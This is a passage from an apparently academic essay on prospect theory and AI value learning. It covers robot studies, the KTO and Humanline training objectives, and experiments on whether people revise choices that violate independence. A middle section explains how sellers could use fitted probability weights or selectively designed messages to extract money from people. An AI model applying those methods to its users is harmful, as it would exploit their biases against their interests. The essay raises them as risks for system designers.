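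Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, asked 30 people to imagine driving a rental car towards a yellow light. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would get a $500 ticket. If they stopped, they would return the car late and pay a fine. The researchers varied the chance of a red light between 5% and 95%, how much people knew about it, and whether they had to answer within eight seconds. Most people stopped in every version, including those with a 5% chance of a red light, where accelerating would have cost them less on average. In other questions, where one option was much better on average, people chose it 93% of the time, so they were not just answering carelessly.

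When a red light was unlikely, a noisily rational model that uses only average outcomes could at best predict an even split between stopping and not stopping. The prospect-theory model matched people's choices much better in this case. The two models did about equally well when a red light was likely and stopping was the better option.

In a second task, people stacked cups together with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, for an average of 21 points. A large majority of the 50 people surveyed online chose the stable tower. Ten others then built towers with the actual robot and chose the stable one in 75% of trials. The robot often reached for the cup they wanted when its model predicted they would choose the higher average, but moved out of their way when it used the prospect-theory model. People finished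 significantly faster with the prospect-theory version and rated it as more efficient, though their preference for working with it fell just short of statistical significance.

The study shows that better predictions can help people, but it is weaker evidence for probability weighting. Kwon and colleagues call the stable tower suboptimal, yet people lost only one point on average by choosing it. As with the safe coupon, a slightly curved utility function could explain the choice without probability weighting. In the driving and online studies, they also tested each model on the same choices they had fitted it to, which favours the model with more parameters. They warn that a robot with too little data could overfit.

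The robot only had to predict the person's choice to avoid grabbing the same cup, so it did not have to decide whether choosing the stable tower was a mistake. Prediction is also enough for many other tasks, such as driving near other people, and the case for modelling the departures is strongest there. A system that has to choose a gamble for someone must also judge whether their departures are mistakes.

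### Prospect theory in language-model training

Prospect theory has also been used in training language models, but for a different purpose. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. It needs only single responses, each labeled desirable or undesirable, whereas the leading methods at the time learned from pairs of responses in which someone had marked the better one.

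The method compares the model in training, π, with a fixed copy of the model from before training, π_ref. For a response y to a prompt x, the quantity that plays the part of a monetary outcome is

r = log(π(y given x) / π_ref(y given x)),

which is positive if training has made the response more likely. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the responses that the model in training would give, which measures how far the model has moved overall. Training then tries to raise

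v = λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) for desirable responses,

v = λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)) for undesirable ones,

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). A desirable response counts as a gain to the extent that the model has come to favour it by more than z₀. The S-shaped σ replaces the power function of 1992, which made training numerically unstable, and β controls how quickly further gains stop mattering.

KTO matched or beat direct preference optimization, a popular method that learns from pairs, on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. With one 7-billion-parameter model, KTO raised the score on a school mathematics test from 40.0% to 53.5%. Removing the reference point lowered the score to 49.5%. Later papers have built on KTO, including *MR-Align* (2025), which adapts KTO's loss to make reasoning models more factual.

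But KTO uses only part of prospect theory. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave out probability weighting, arguing that people never see the full distribution of a model's responses. KTO also has no loss aversion by default, since λ_D and λ_U are both 1. When they made undesirable responses count twice as much as desirable ones, which is close to the loss aversion of the 1992 students, the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 52.6% to 30.5%. They recommend that desirable responses count between 1 and 1.5 times as much as undesirable ones, after adjusting for the number of each. That is the reverse of loss aversion, though they suggest that the opposite setting may suit tasks such as preventing toxic responses.

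*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) brought back the probability weights. The paper tries to explain why language models usually learn better from responses they generate during training than from a fixed collection. It proposes that people judge a model by what they think it is likely to produce, and that fresh responses come closer to this. If people also overestimate the chance of extreme responses, training should imitate that distortion. The paper proves that a common technique for keeping training stable, which ignores some changes in probability beyond a set limit, is a special case of a sampling method that imitates the distortion.

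Their method makes two changes to existing training procedures. It regularly updates the reference copy of the model, because people's standards shift as the model improves. It also limits the ratio between the probabilities that the model and its reference copy give each token (a word or part of one), normally to between 0.22 and 4.48. Without these changes, when they trained a model to follow instructions, fresh responses gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as fixed data. With the changes, fixed data of good quality did as well as fresh responses, and training ran more than six times faster for one procedure.

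It is unclear how much of this success is due to human perception. Liu and colleagues did not measure how people perceive the chances of different responses, because they consider this intractable. They assumed that the distortion has the same shape as in gambles for money. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference copy, and the limits on probabilities accounted for the rest. The method also worked in mathematics, where the model generated new answers 64 times less often without losing accuracy. A program checks those answers, so human perception of probability does not affect the score. Liu and colleagues suggest that perception may still matter because models reason in human language, but more stable training seems a simpler explanation.

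Both methods borrow the form of prospect theory to design a training objective, and their results measure how well that objective trains a model. Neither method infers what anyone values from choices between gambles. A person who labels a response sees one piece of text without probabilities, and the "gains" are changes in a model's log-probabilities. A designer deciding whether to fit probability weights for a particular person has to look at that person's choices under risk.

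### What to do with the fitted weights

Suppose a learner has fitted the woman's weights perfectly and knows she would pay up to $7.80 for a ticket with a 10% chance of $42.10, which returns $4.20 on average. Critics of modelling can point out that this knowledge gives the learner no reason either to respect her weights and buy the ticket for her at $6, or to correct them and refuse. The model makes the disagreement between these two approaches more precise but doesn't settle it.

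A designer can settle the question by assumption. Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, take a person's value function and probability weights as given and leave inferring people's preferences to future work. They develop an algorithm that maximises the prospect-theory value of the total reward. It applies the weights in full, and one surprising consequence is that the best policy may have to choose at random.

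The woman's weights show why. Suppose she can have $18 for sure or a 10% chance of $100, which she values at $18.60. If a system tosses a coin to decide between them, she has a 5% chance of $100, a 50% chance of $18 and a 45% chance of nothing. Her weights value this combination at about $18.80, more than either option on its own, because overweighting small chances makes the 5% chance of $100 especially attractive. A system that maximised value according to her weights would therefore toss the coin rather than give her the option she likes better. She might well object, and the system could not infer that from her fitted parameters.

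A more serious worry is that someone could use the fitted weights against the person they describe. A person with the 1992 parameters who treats the price of a ticket as a loss would pay about $27 for a one-in-a-million chance of $1 million and about $230 for a one-in-a-billion chance of $1 billion. Both tickets return $1 on average. Making the odds a thousand times longer divides the weight of winning by only about 68, while making the prize a thousand times bigger multiplies its value by about 437. A seller can therefore keep raising the price by offering bigger prizes at longer odds.

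Azevedo and Gottlieb (2012), in *Risk-neutral firms can extract unbounded profits from consumers with prospect theory preferences*, proved that this happens under conditions that virtually all the usual formulas satisfy. The unlimited profits arise partly from how the formulas behave at tiny probabilities, far outside the range where Tversky and Kahneman claimed a good fit. At more ordinary odds, sellers can still exploit people, but to a lesser extent. A seller who knew the woman's weights could charge her $7 for the $4.20 ticket.

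*Persuading Risk-Conscious Agents* (Anunrojwong, Iyer and Lingenbrink, 2022) shows that people who violate expected utility are also open to manipulation through information. In a story based on one of its examples, a product suits a customer in three of four equally likely situations. She dislikes uncertainty and buys only if she is at least two-thirds sure which of the three she is in. At first she gives each situation a probability of 25%, so she does not buy.

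The seller knows the customer's situation and commits to a rule for sending one of three messages. In each of the three good situations, the seller sends the message that corresponds to it, and in the bad one, the seller picks a message at random. The customer knows this rule. Whichever message she receives, she correctly concludes that there is a 75% chance she is in the corresponding situation, so she always buys, even when the product is useless to her.

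This could not happen to someone who maximises expected utility. Her beliefs after hearing a message, averaged over the possible messages, must equal her beliefs beforehand. Expected utility is linear in those beliefs, so if buying looked worthwhile after every possible message, it would have looked worthwhile before any message arrived. A seller can still influence her with selective information, but cannot get her to buy every time if she would have refused at the outset.

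Defenders of modelling can reply that leaving the weights out of the model would not protect anyone. A system that earns money from sales can learn by trial and error which tickets people overpay for, without representing probability weights. The danger comes from its goal of selling. Explicit weights at least let a designer or regulator check how much of an offer's appeal depends on them. A system with data only on what people accept would treat $20 for the one-in-a-million ticket as a good sale, because the buyer would pay $27, even though the ticket returns only $1 on average.

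The protection is weaker against selective information, because the customer's purchases can follow from correct beliefs about the chances. A system acting on her behalf would have to share what it knows. If it told her which situation she was in, she would buy in the three good ones and not in the bad one.

Knowing both values can also reduce the number of decisions that depend on the dispute about her weights. If the same ticket costs $3, the system can buy it for the woman, because it is worth more than that with or without her weights. At $10, the system should refuse on either view. Between $4.20 and $7.80, the two values lead to different decisions, so the system has good reason to ask her. These limits are only as reliable as the fitted model, so a system that is unsure of her parameters should ask over a wider range of prices.

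## The case for asking people to reconsider, and what they do when asked

Asking the woman whether to buy a ticket at $6 settles only that purchase. A system could also ask about the pattern behind her answers by showing her that two of her choices conflict with the independence axiom, explaining why, and letting her change either one. On this view, a choice she takes back was a mistake, and a choice she keeps after understanding the conflict is part of what she wants.

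The view rests on a definition of rationality from the economist Itzhak Gilboa. In *Questions in Decision Theory* (2010), he calls a way of behaving rational for a person if she does not wish to change it after seeing an analysis of it. The analysis may not include new facts, so someone who regrets a bet only because she lost it has not shown that the bet was irrational. Under a later version, which the economist Peter Hammond quotes, it also matters whether she would want to choose differently in similar circumstances in future. By this test, Savage's answers in Paris contained a mistake because he took one of them back. Someone else who gave the same answers and still wanted to keep them after hearing the same argument would be right to do so.

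Both sides of the dispute over correction can accept this test because it does not assume that expected utility is the right standard. It can even count against choices that satisfy the axioms. For example, someone who picks the safer lottery in both of Allais's problems may hear his reasons and decide that she prefers the riskier lottery in the second.

An AI system could run the test with many people, since it can search records of their choices for conflicts. If someone once took the sure $30 and later the 20% chance of $45, the system could show her the two problems side by side and explain why independence requires the same choice in both. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker preferred this kind of session to their own formulas, but human analysts have time for only a few clients.

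The test does not distinguish people who reject the argument from people who don't understand it. A person who cannot follow the explanation will not change her choices, and Gilboa accepts that her behaviour then counts as rational. To infer her values, an AI system has to find out whether she understood the argument. Experimenters have faced the same difficulty since the 1960s.

### From arguments to adopted rules

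In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon gave people problems designed to make them violate principles of rational choice, discussed the violations with them and let them change their answers. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) cites his work as early evidence that people find transitivity compelling and want to correct violations of it. It also points out that early studies of this kind had small samples and let the experimenter guide the discussion. People may have changed their answers because the experimenter seemed to know the right one.

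In 1974, Slovic and Tversky used written arguments instead. Each of their 29 subjects answered a version of Allais's problems and then read an argument against their own answers. Those who had violated the axiom read Savage's case for it, and the rest read Allais's case against it. Few of the violators changed their minds, and violating the axiom remained the most common response. But the prizes were imaginary, and 29 people are too few to measure how persuasive either argument was.

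In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) let people commit to a principle before they could break it. Their 110 subjects, mostly students at Ohio State University, first looked at abstract rules drawn with coloured circles. The rule for independence was that someone who prefers black to grey also prefers a mixture of black and white to the same mixture of grey and white. The colours stood for lotteries that the subjects had not seen. For each rule, subjects decided whether the experimenters should use it to choose for them or let them choose for themselves. Each person's earnings depended on one decision picked at random from the whole experiment. On average, about 85% of subjects adopted each of the six axioms in the experiment, and 83% adopted independence.

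The subjects then chose between real lotteries with prizes of up to $30. They violated an axiom 30% of the time if they had adopted it and 24% of the time if they had not, a difference that could easily be chance. Three-quarters of the subjects who had adopted independence violated it at least once in three tests. The experimenters then showed subjects each conflict between an axiom they had adopted and their choices. Subjects could change their choices, drop the axiom, do both, or leave everything as it was.

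| Rule that people had adopted and then violated | Violations | Left inconsistent | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms, laboratory | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Independence, certainty-effect problem only | 37 | 57% | 11% | 30% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% |

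In the few remaining cases, people changed both the rule and their choices, or made changes that still violated the rule.

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude from the first row that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. When people resolved a conflict, they usually changed their choices to fit the axiom. But simpler principles raise this average considerably. People who had answered the same question differently on two occasions fixed the discrepancy 79% of the time, whereas people who had violated independence most often changed nothing. In the problem closest to the one with $30 and $45, subjects chose between a sure $10 and an 80% chance of $13.50, and then between the same prizes at a quarter of the probabilities. People who had adopted independence violated it 37 times in this problem, and only 11 of those cases ended with choices that fitted it.

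It is hard to tell why people leave a conflict unresolved. They may be tired. Subjects left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise choices under a given axiom and 40% at their last, though this difference could be due to chance. In another version of the experiment, people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves instead of adopting a rule, so they adopted more rules and faced more conflicts. The share they left unresolved rose from 33% to 65%. But some people may want both the rule and the exception. Nielsen and Rehbeck cite an argument by Gilboa and two colleagues that a person whose preference in one case conflicts with a general rule does not have to give up either.

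### Do people revise towards any rule?

To find out whether people simply like rules, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom. The last row of the table shows the opposite of independence, under which someone who prefers black to grey prefers the mixture containing grey. Only 14% adopted it in the laboratory, which suggests that most people could tell a sensible rule from an absurd one. In an online experiment with 500 people, 25% adopted the opposite rule and 75% adopted independence.

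Yet the online participants who had adopted the absurd rule changed their choices to fit it in 31% of violations, the same share as for independence. Some may have been confused, and others may have gone along with whatever they had already agreed to. The same things could explain many of the revisions towards independence.

Scores on a test of reflective thinking raise another doubt. Participants with below-average scores were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop the axiom (36% against 17%). Those with above-average scores did the two about equally often (27% and 30%). If careful thought led people to agree with Savage, we would expect higher scorers to favor independence more than lower scorers did.

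Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the original data one axiom at a time, giving each person equal weight. People revised their choices towards an axiom significantly more often than towards its opposite for only two of the six axioms, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The second requires that someone who picks an option from a set of three still picks it after one of the others is removed, and is a different condition from the independence axiom.

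For the independence axiom, Bayle and colleagues found no significant difference in the laboratory or online. The laboratory result is weak evidence because it includes only 29 violations of the opposite rule. The online result is much stronger because it includes hundreds of violations of each rule.

Bayle and colleagues also collected new data from 451 people online, but tested only the irrelevant-alternatives axiom. People who had adopted and violated the axiom revised 21% of their violations to fit it, compared with 7% for its opposite. This supports the original finding for that axiom but adds no evidence about independence. However, 51% of participants adopted the opposite of the axiom, so adopting an abstract rule online may reveal little about what a person believes.

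They suggest that people violate independence because they really do reject it. They also offer an alternative explanation, that the axiom is too complex for people to recognise when they have broken it. The low rate of revision is consistent with both. Of 86 later papers that cite the original experiment, Bayle and colleagues count 55 that use it to support the view that violations are mistakes people are willing to revise. A designer should not use the 47% average to extend that view to independence.

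### Independence in small steps

People who find independence hard to grasp as a whole might judge it better in parts. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) divided it into six principles that they thought anyone could assess without a long explanation. One is that a gamble whose prize is another gamble should be exactly as good as a single gamble with the same overall chances. Together with transitivity, completeness and continuity, the six principles imply expected utility.

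The researchers asked 596 Cornell students to imagine investing for retirement. A student might choose between a safe and a risky portfolio at 35, then choose again at 50 after the risky one had risen or fallen. The outcomes were the sums they would have to live on each year from age 65. The students made the same choices in several formats, such as a tree of successive decisions and a single list of outcomes. When two answers conflicted, the researchers showed the student both and asked whether it made sense to choose the same way in both questions or differently. Students could then change one answer, both or neither.

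Of these students, 237 came back two to four weeks later and went through the process again. Their inconsistent choices across formats fell from 22.4% of those possible at the start to 8.4% by the end of the second session, and their violations of transitivity fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. The students also reviewed pairs of answers that were already consistent. They changed only 1.9% of these, compared with 46% of the inconsistent pairs, so they were not changing answers just because someone had asked about them.

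Violations of one principle, however, did not decline. This principle holds that a person should make the same choice whether or not she knows the history that led up to it, including what could have happened but did not. Allais and Machina rejected much the same idea when they argued that risks a person has already run can bear on what she should do next. The students' answers suggest that people still hold this objection to expected utility after reflection, even if they accept the other axioms.

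This is the best evidence that reconsidering moves people towards expected utility, but it has limits. All the uncertain events had chances of 25% or 50%, so the experiment did not test the very small chances that people tend to overweight most. A person might also accept each small step and still object when she sees what the steps together imply about Allais's choices. And the students may have taken the question as a hint that they had made a mistake. Benjamin and colleagues regard this pressure to change answers as the main limitation of every method that explains to people how they have violated an axiom. The consistent pairs cannot rule it out, because nothing about those pairs suggested a mistake.

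### The written arguments again, with real money

Half a century after Slovic and Tversky's 1974 experiment, the economists Humphrey and Kruse repeated it with 147 students in Osnabrück, using real prizes. At first, 60 students violated the axiom and 87 satisfied it. After each student had read the argument against their own answers, 61 violated it. Bayle and colleagues treat the study as a successful replication.

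The total stayed stable even though many people changed their answers. Savage's argument persuaded 32 of the 60 violators to satisfy the axiom, and Allais's argument persuaded 31 of the 87 others to adopt his pattern. By Gilboa's test, 32 people had made a mistake by violating expected utility and 31 had made one by satisfying it. Of those who initially showed Allais's pattern, 17 kept it and 16 changed their answers to satisfy the axiom.

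The arguments also changed which violations people made. Beforehand, violations in Allais's direction were not significantly more common than violations in the reverse direction, in which people gamble when the alternative is certain and choose the safer option when it is not. Afterwards, 50 students showed Allais's pattern and only 11 showed the reverse. Most students who started with the reverse pattern gave it up after reading Savage's argument. Nobody had offered a reason for keeping it, and there may be no good one. A learner that treats all violations of independence alike would miss this difference.

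Humphrey and Kruse conclude that Allais was right to call his pattern of choices reasonable. Their results do show that many people find his reasons persuasive. But after reading a short argument, more than a third of those given Allais's and more than half of those given Savage's changed their answers, so neither the first answers nor the second look like settled values.

### When people can say no to the axiom

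In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) redesigned Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment to make disagreement easier. They called each rule a "choice assistant" and left out the absurd opposites. They displayed the lotteries so that people could see which option would pay more for each number the computer might draw. At the end, people reviewed all their choices that bore on an axiom at once, whether or not they had adopted or violated it.

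The main analysis covers 237 people in Bonn and four axioms. Under one of these axioms, branch independence, changing an outcome that two lotteries share should not reverse a person's preference between them, as it does in Allais's problems. Only 40% of people in Bonn adopted this axiom at the start, compared with 82% in Ohio.

Herweg and colleagues classed a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and changed her choices to fit it, and as intentional if she ended up rejecting the axiom and still violated it. About a quarter of the records, one per person for each axiom, contained a violation of one of these two kinds, and 70% of those were intentional. The share was 91% for branch independence. In Ohio, by contrast, people who had adopted branch independence changed their choices to fit it after 12 of 22 violations, and nobody dropped the axiom.

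The label "intentional" may be too strong. Even for stochastic dominance, 45% of the clear violations counted as intentional, although Allais himself thought that no rational person would choose a dominated lottery. Someone who ignores the assistant at the start, chooses carelessly and changes nothing at the end also gets this label, even though she may have no view about the axiom.

### Why the answers differ

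Part of the difference between the Ohio and Bonn results comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered a revision only to people who had adopted a rule and then broken it, which left out anyone who had rejected the rule from the start. When Herweg and colleagues likewise counted only people who had adopted each axiom, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for every axiom. It fell to 13% for dominance, so most of these people treated their violations as mistakes, but it was still 63% for branch independence.

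The remaining gap must have other causes. The absurd rules in Ohio may have made the real axioms look better by comparison. Nielsen and Rehbeck included them to measure how willing people were to agree with anything, and since only about one person in ten adopted each, that willingness seems to have been modest. But this does not show how many people would have adopted independence if they had never seen its opposite. Adoption of dominance was only a little lower in Bonn than in Ohio, at 83% against 90%, while adoption of branch independence was less than half as high. The change in design may therefore have mattered most for branch independence, the principle people have the most reason to question. Because Herweg and colleagues changed several things at once, we cannot tell how much of the difference came from removing the absurd rules.

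People's responses could also depend on how abstractly the principle is presented. When black, grey and white stand for unknown lotteries, independence seems to have no drawbacks. Allais's reason for rejecting it appears only when one of the lotteries is a sure million. Written arguments about particular choices let people see what they would give up by following it. But Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that accepting an argument about one pair of choices does not commit anyone to a general rule. They also acknowledge that their pictures make it hard to tell whether someone rejects a rule or does not understand it.

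The displays in Bonn made the possibility of regret easy to see. In one problem, both lotteries gave a 20% chance of €30, but the better one gave a 42% chance of €9 and the worse one a 38% chance. The worse one paid €30 on twenty of the hundred possible numbers, and the better one paid nothing on those same twenty. Of the people who saw the outcomes matched up this way, 52% chose a dominated lottery at least once in two such problems. Another 112 people saw the same lotteries as plain lists of prizes and chances, and none of them chose a dominated one.

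The display therefore strongly affected what people chose first, but it had much less effect on whether they stood by their violations of the other axioms. With plain lists, 87% of clear violations of branch independence were intentional, close to the 91% with the other displays. Visible regret does not explain why people in Bonn and Ohio responded so differently to that axiom.

People may also have wanted to please the experimenter. Nielsen and Rehbeck told subjects that their choices were inconsistent with a rule they had adopted, which could sound like a criticism. Herweg and colleagues told theirs only what the assistant would have picked. Humphrey and Kruse's results suggest that people do not simply obey, since Savage's argument changed significantly more minds than Allais's. In related work, Kruse found that people who saw both arguments switched about as often as people who saw only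 the argument against their own choices. But some people will follow a prompt they have no good reason to follow, like the online participants who revised their choices to fit an absurd rule.

### What a system would have to get right

An experimenter's wording affects a few hundred students, but if an AI system put the same question to all its users, the wording would bias its inferences about their values in the same direction. Collecting more answers would not reveal the error. The system might conclude that most people's violations are mistakes if it called independence a rule of good reasoning, but that most are deliberate if it called independence an optional aid.

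The wording can mislead a learner even when the person sincerely accepts independence. Suppose the woman who values every dollar equally has taken the sure $30 in one problem and the 20% chance of $45 in the other. She agrees that her choices should match, but she could change either one. If the system presents the second problem as the two-stage game from 1981, in which most people took the $30, she may well change her second answer. If it instead tells her that the 80% chance of $45 pays $36 on average, she might change her first.

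Both revisions satisfy the axiom, but they lead the learner to different conclusions about what she values. If she settles on two gambles, an expected-utility learner infers that u(30) is less than 0.8u(45), which is true of her. If she settles on two safe choices, it infers that u(30) is more than 0.8u(45). That would mean a dollar between $30 and $45 is worth, on average, less than half as much to her as one of the first $30, which is false. Her original answers showed that something besides utility was affecting her choices. The revised answers no longer show this, so a system should also keep the originals and record which answer she changed and what it had told her.

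The experiments provide little evidence on whether people usually become more or less cautious when they revise their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck chose their problems to produce violations and did not try to measure this. Benjamin and colleagues found no systematic change in average caution, although their estimates were imprecise. They did find that the variance of the random noise in people's answers fell by 70%. Reconsidered choices may therefore be useful to a learner even if they do not settle whether independence is binding.

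The system could reduce its influence on her answers by presenting the best argument on each side and including some pairs of choices that do not conflict, so that being asked about a pair does not imply she made a mistake. It could also ask her to explain in her own words why two choices conflict before it treats her refusal to change them as a considered view. If she gives one answer when the system presents independence as a rule and another when it shows her the tickets, it should stay uncertain whether her weights are mistakes.

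Asking people to reconsider takes time. The students who attended both of Benjamin and colleagues' sessions spent nearly two hours in total on the survey. When Nielsen and Rehbeck had subjects rank an extra dollar against the chance to have their reconsidered choices count, only 46% ranked the chance higher for at least one axiom. A system should probably save these conversations for high-stakes decisions where the person's answer would change what it does, such as how to invest a pension.

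The system also has to decide what to do if she accepts independence as a rule but still wants the sure $30. In the Ohio experiment, adopting a rule meant letting the experimenters apply it to lotteries the person had not seen, which is close to what a value learner does when it acts on someone's behalf. She could therefore authorise the system to use independence in unfamiliar decisions while keeping her own choice in this one. The system would have to ask her for that permission, because neither her choice of the $30 nor her acceptance of independence implies it.

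## Whether probability weighting and loss aversion are errors of calculation

Before a system asks the woman whether she endorses her weights, it could check whether they have anything to do with risk. She values a 10% chance of $100 at $18.60. Suppose there are a hundred boxes, ten with $100 inside and ninety empty. If she receives the contents of one box picked at random, she has her 10% chance. If she receives a hundredth of the total instead, she gets $10 for certain. Suppose she values that share at $18.60 too. She can't be expressing a taste for long shots, because the payment is certain. She has failed to work out that her share is worth $10.

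Respecting a person's probability weights makes sense only if they express her attitude to risk. If they come from the difficulty of valuing a complicated option, they are weak evidence of what she wants, and an AI system should correct for them when inferring her values. A system that models the weights could still use them to predict her choices, but it would be modeling how she handles complicated options.

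### Lotteries without risk

In the main experiment of *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024), 184 people recruited online valued 12 lotteries and what Oprea calls their mirrors. A mirror has the same boxes as its lottery but pays their average for certain. Participants did half of the tasks in each of two blocks, and the order of the blocks was random.

Ten of the tasks had a gain or a loss of $25 in 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 of the boxes and nothing in the rest. As in the 1992 experiment, people priced the boxes by choosing between them and a series of sure amounts, which here rose in steps of $1. The other two tasks measured loss aversion. Half the boxes held a loss of $10 or $15, the other half held a gain, and people showed how large the gain had to be before they would take the boxes rather than nothing.

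Both the lotteries and their mirrors produced the fourfold pattern that Tversky and Kahneman had found in 1992, and the pattern was on average 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. The median difference between a person's answers to a lottery and to its mirror was zero in every task.

Loss aversion was about 80% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. In the lotteries, people wanted a gain between 1.5 and almost 2 times the loss. A mirror pays the average for certain, and that average is positive whenever the gain is bigger than the loss, so demanding a larger gain does not protect anyone from a loss. Someone who required a $16 gain to accept a $10 loss was turning down a certain $2 when the gain was $14.

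People who showed the patterns more strongly in lotteries also tended to show them more strongly in mirrors (correlation 0.62). Oprea sorted people by whether their average answer differed from the boxes' average value by at least one step of the price list. By this measure, 59% showed the patterns at least as strongly in mirrors as in lotteries, 22% showed them in both but more strongly in lotteries, and 14% showed them only in lotteries.

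Hard arithmetic does not seem to be the cause, since using four boxes instead of a hundred made little difference. Oprea suggests that people avoid the effort of setting the problem up and settle for a rough guess. In line with this, the patterns were stronger among people who answered quickly, gave different answers to the same question or did badly on a test of reflective thinking. They were weaker among 113 students who played for five times as much money. Among these students, the fourfold pattern was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was only 54% as strong.

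Oprea concludes that the patterns "tell us little about tastes for risk or loss" and that nobody should build them into measures of welfare. He leaves open whether people have such tastes and claims only that their valuations of lotteries do not reliably reveal them.

### Whether people understood the mirrors

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed Oprea's data in 2025, and Simonsohn set out their critique on the blog Data Colada. Before the tasks, Oprea's participants had answered four multiple-choice questions about a lottery and four about its mirror, retrying each question until they got it right. Three-quarters made at least one mistake. The median person in the remaining quarter valued the mirrors at exactly what the mirrors paid out, and valued the lotteries much as prospect theory predicts.

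The critics suspect that some people mistook the mirrors for lotteries and that others answered more or less at random. In Oprea's experiments, 21% of people valued some prospect above a plainly better one, for example by paying more for a 10% chance of $25 than for a 90% chance. In earlier studies, about 3% did.

Random answers are a serious problem here because they can look like probability weighting. Someone who picks any value between $0 and $25 with equal chance averages $12.50, whatever the boxes contain. Suppose one person in five does this and the other four value every lottery at its average payoff. The group's mean value for a 10% chance of $25 is then 0.8 × 2.50 + 0.2 × 12.50 = $4.50, which looks like a weight of 0.18. For a 90% chance the mean is $20.50, which looks like a weight of 0.82. A learner that fitted one weighting function to the group would find small chances overweighted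 and large ones underweighted, even though nobody in the group weights probabilities. The same people would answer at random in the mirrors, which would also help explain the correlation.

In his *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) argues that the critics got their result by combining a severe exclusion rule with the median. When he kept their rule but used means, people who had made no mistakes still departed from the true value of the mirrors in the direction of prospect theory, significantly so in every task he examined. Their answers to lotteries and mirrors were also still correlated, at above 0.5. He adds that the questions were meant to teach people the rules and that they worked, since the share who got a mirror question wrong fell by more than half between the first question and the last. Only 10% of people treated the mirror as a lottery in all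 three questions that could reveal this mistake.

Simonsohn (2025), in *“Complexity” 2*, defended the use of medians. For most mirrors, the median was the same in all 150 random resamplings of the data. Few people gave values near the means. In the mirror with ten full boxes, only about 3% did.

Both sides may be right about their own statistic. Most people who understood the rules valued the mirrors correctly, while a minority made errors that moved the mean. Oprea points out that about three-quarters of the errors ran in the direction prospect theory predicts. But random answers would produce a similar pattern, since a mirror with ten full boxes pays $2.50 and nine-tenths of a scale from $0 to $25 lies above that. He accepts that careless answers may contribute and counts them among the mental shortcuts he set out to study.

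Random answers and lazy shortcuts have the same consequence for a value learner, because neither expresses a value. But it matters whether these errors also explain the patterns in other experiments. Random answers cannot explain the reversal with $30 and $45, since noise can shrink a majority but not reverse it. They also cannot explain why the median student in 1992 valued a 50% chance of $100 at only $36, since random answers would have averaged $50.

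Two experiments have replaced the price lists with simple choices between a sure amount and either a lottery or a mirror, with conflicting results. According to Oprea, Ferdinand Vieider found that people chose almost identically with lotteries and mirrors. Wu found large differences. With lotteries, people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones, but with mirrors the probability made no difference. But only about half of Wu's subjects chose the 10% lottery, so his results show less risk-taking for unlikely gains than prospect theory would suggest.

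### The evidence from 2026

The largest test so far comes from the experiments in which Bernheim and colleagues traced most of the resemblance to people who mistook riskless tasks for risky ones. One of these experiments used Oprea's kind of display with 1,200 new people. Each task offered a choice between a sure sum and a bag of tickets worth, on average, either $1 more or $1 less. Someone who always took the higher average would choose the sure sum half the time. The table shows how often people chose it, split by whether they had made mistakes on the comprehension questions. It also shows the certainty effect, measured as the percentage-point drop in the share of people choosing the safer option when both probabilities were divided by five.

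| | Chose the sure sum, with risk | Chose the sure sum, no risk | Certainty effect, with risk | Certainty effect, no risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 81% | 49% | 16 points | 0 points |
| Some mistakes | 75% | 58% | 10 points | 4 points |

Among people who made no mistakes, the caution disappeared when there was no risk. These results are also evidence against Oprea's argument that mistakes in the questions mainly reveal a lack of effort. If careless people produced the patterns, careful people should have shown them less in the risky tasks, but they showed them slightly more. In Oprea's own data, by contrast, people who made more mistakes showed the patterns more strongly in both lotteries and mirrors.

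In another of their experiments, people wrote down what each option could pay before they chose. In 12% of the riskless tasks, they described a certain payment as a gamble. In those cases they chose the "safe" option 71% of the time, compared with 53% in the other riskless tasks. People who made mistakes on the practice questions were more likely to confuse the two later, even though their answers had been corrected.

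This is good evidence that the certainty effect and caution about small bets are not just failures to calculate. Loss aversion and the liking for long shots remain more doubtful. The experiment included no losses, so the finding that loss aversion is 54% to 80% as strong in mirrors has still not been tested in a way that screens out confusion. People leaned towards the sure sum across the whole range of probabilities, which went down to 10%. The evidence for the liking for long shots, which gives the woman her weight of 0.186, therefore comes mostly from experiments that ask people to price a lottery, where careless answers distort the results most.

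### Whether the finding counts against prospect theory

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that riskless choices can show the same patterns, though he agrees with the critics that better experiments are needed. He disagrees about what this implies. Kahneman and Tversky never presented probability weighting and loss aversion as rational. In 1979 they wrote that such departures from expected utility must have "normatively unacceptable consequences", and they derived both patterns from general facts about perception, such as the way people judge brightness or temperature relative to what they are used to. If the patterns come from perception, they should be expected in riskless choices too. In Wakker's view, complexity helps explain probability weighting but does not replace it.

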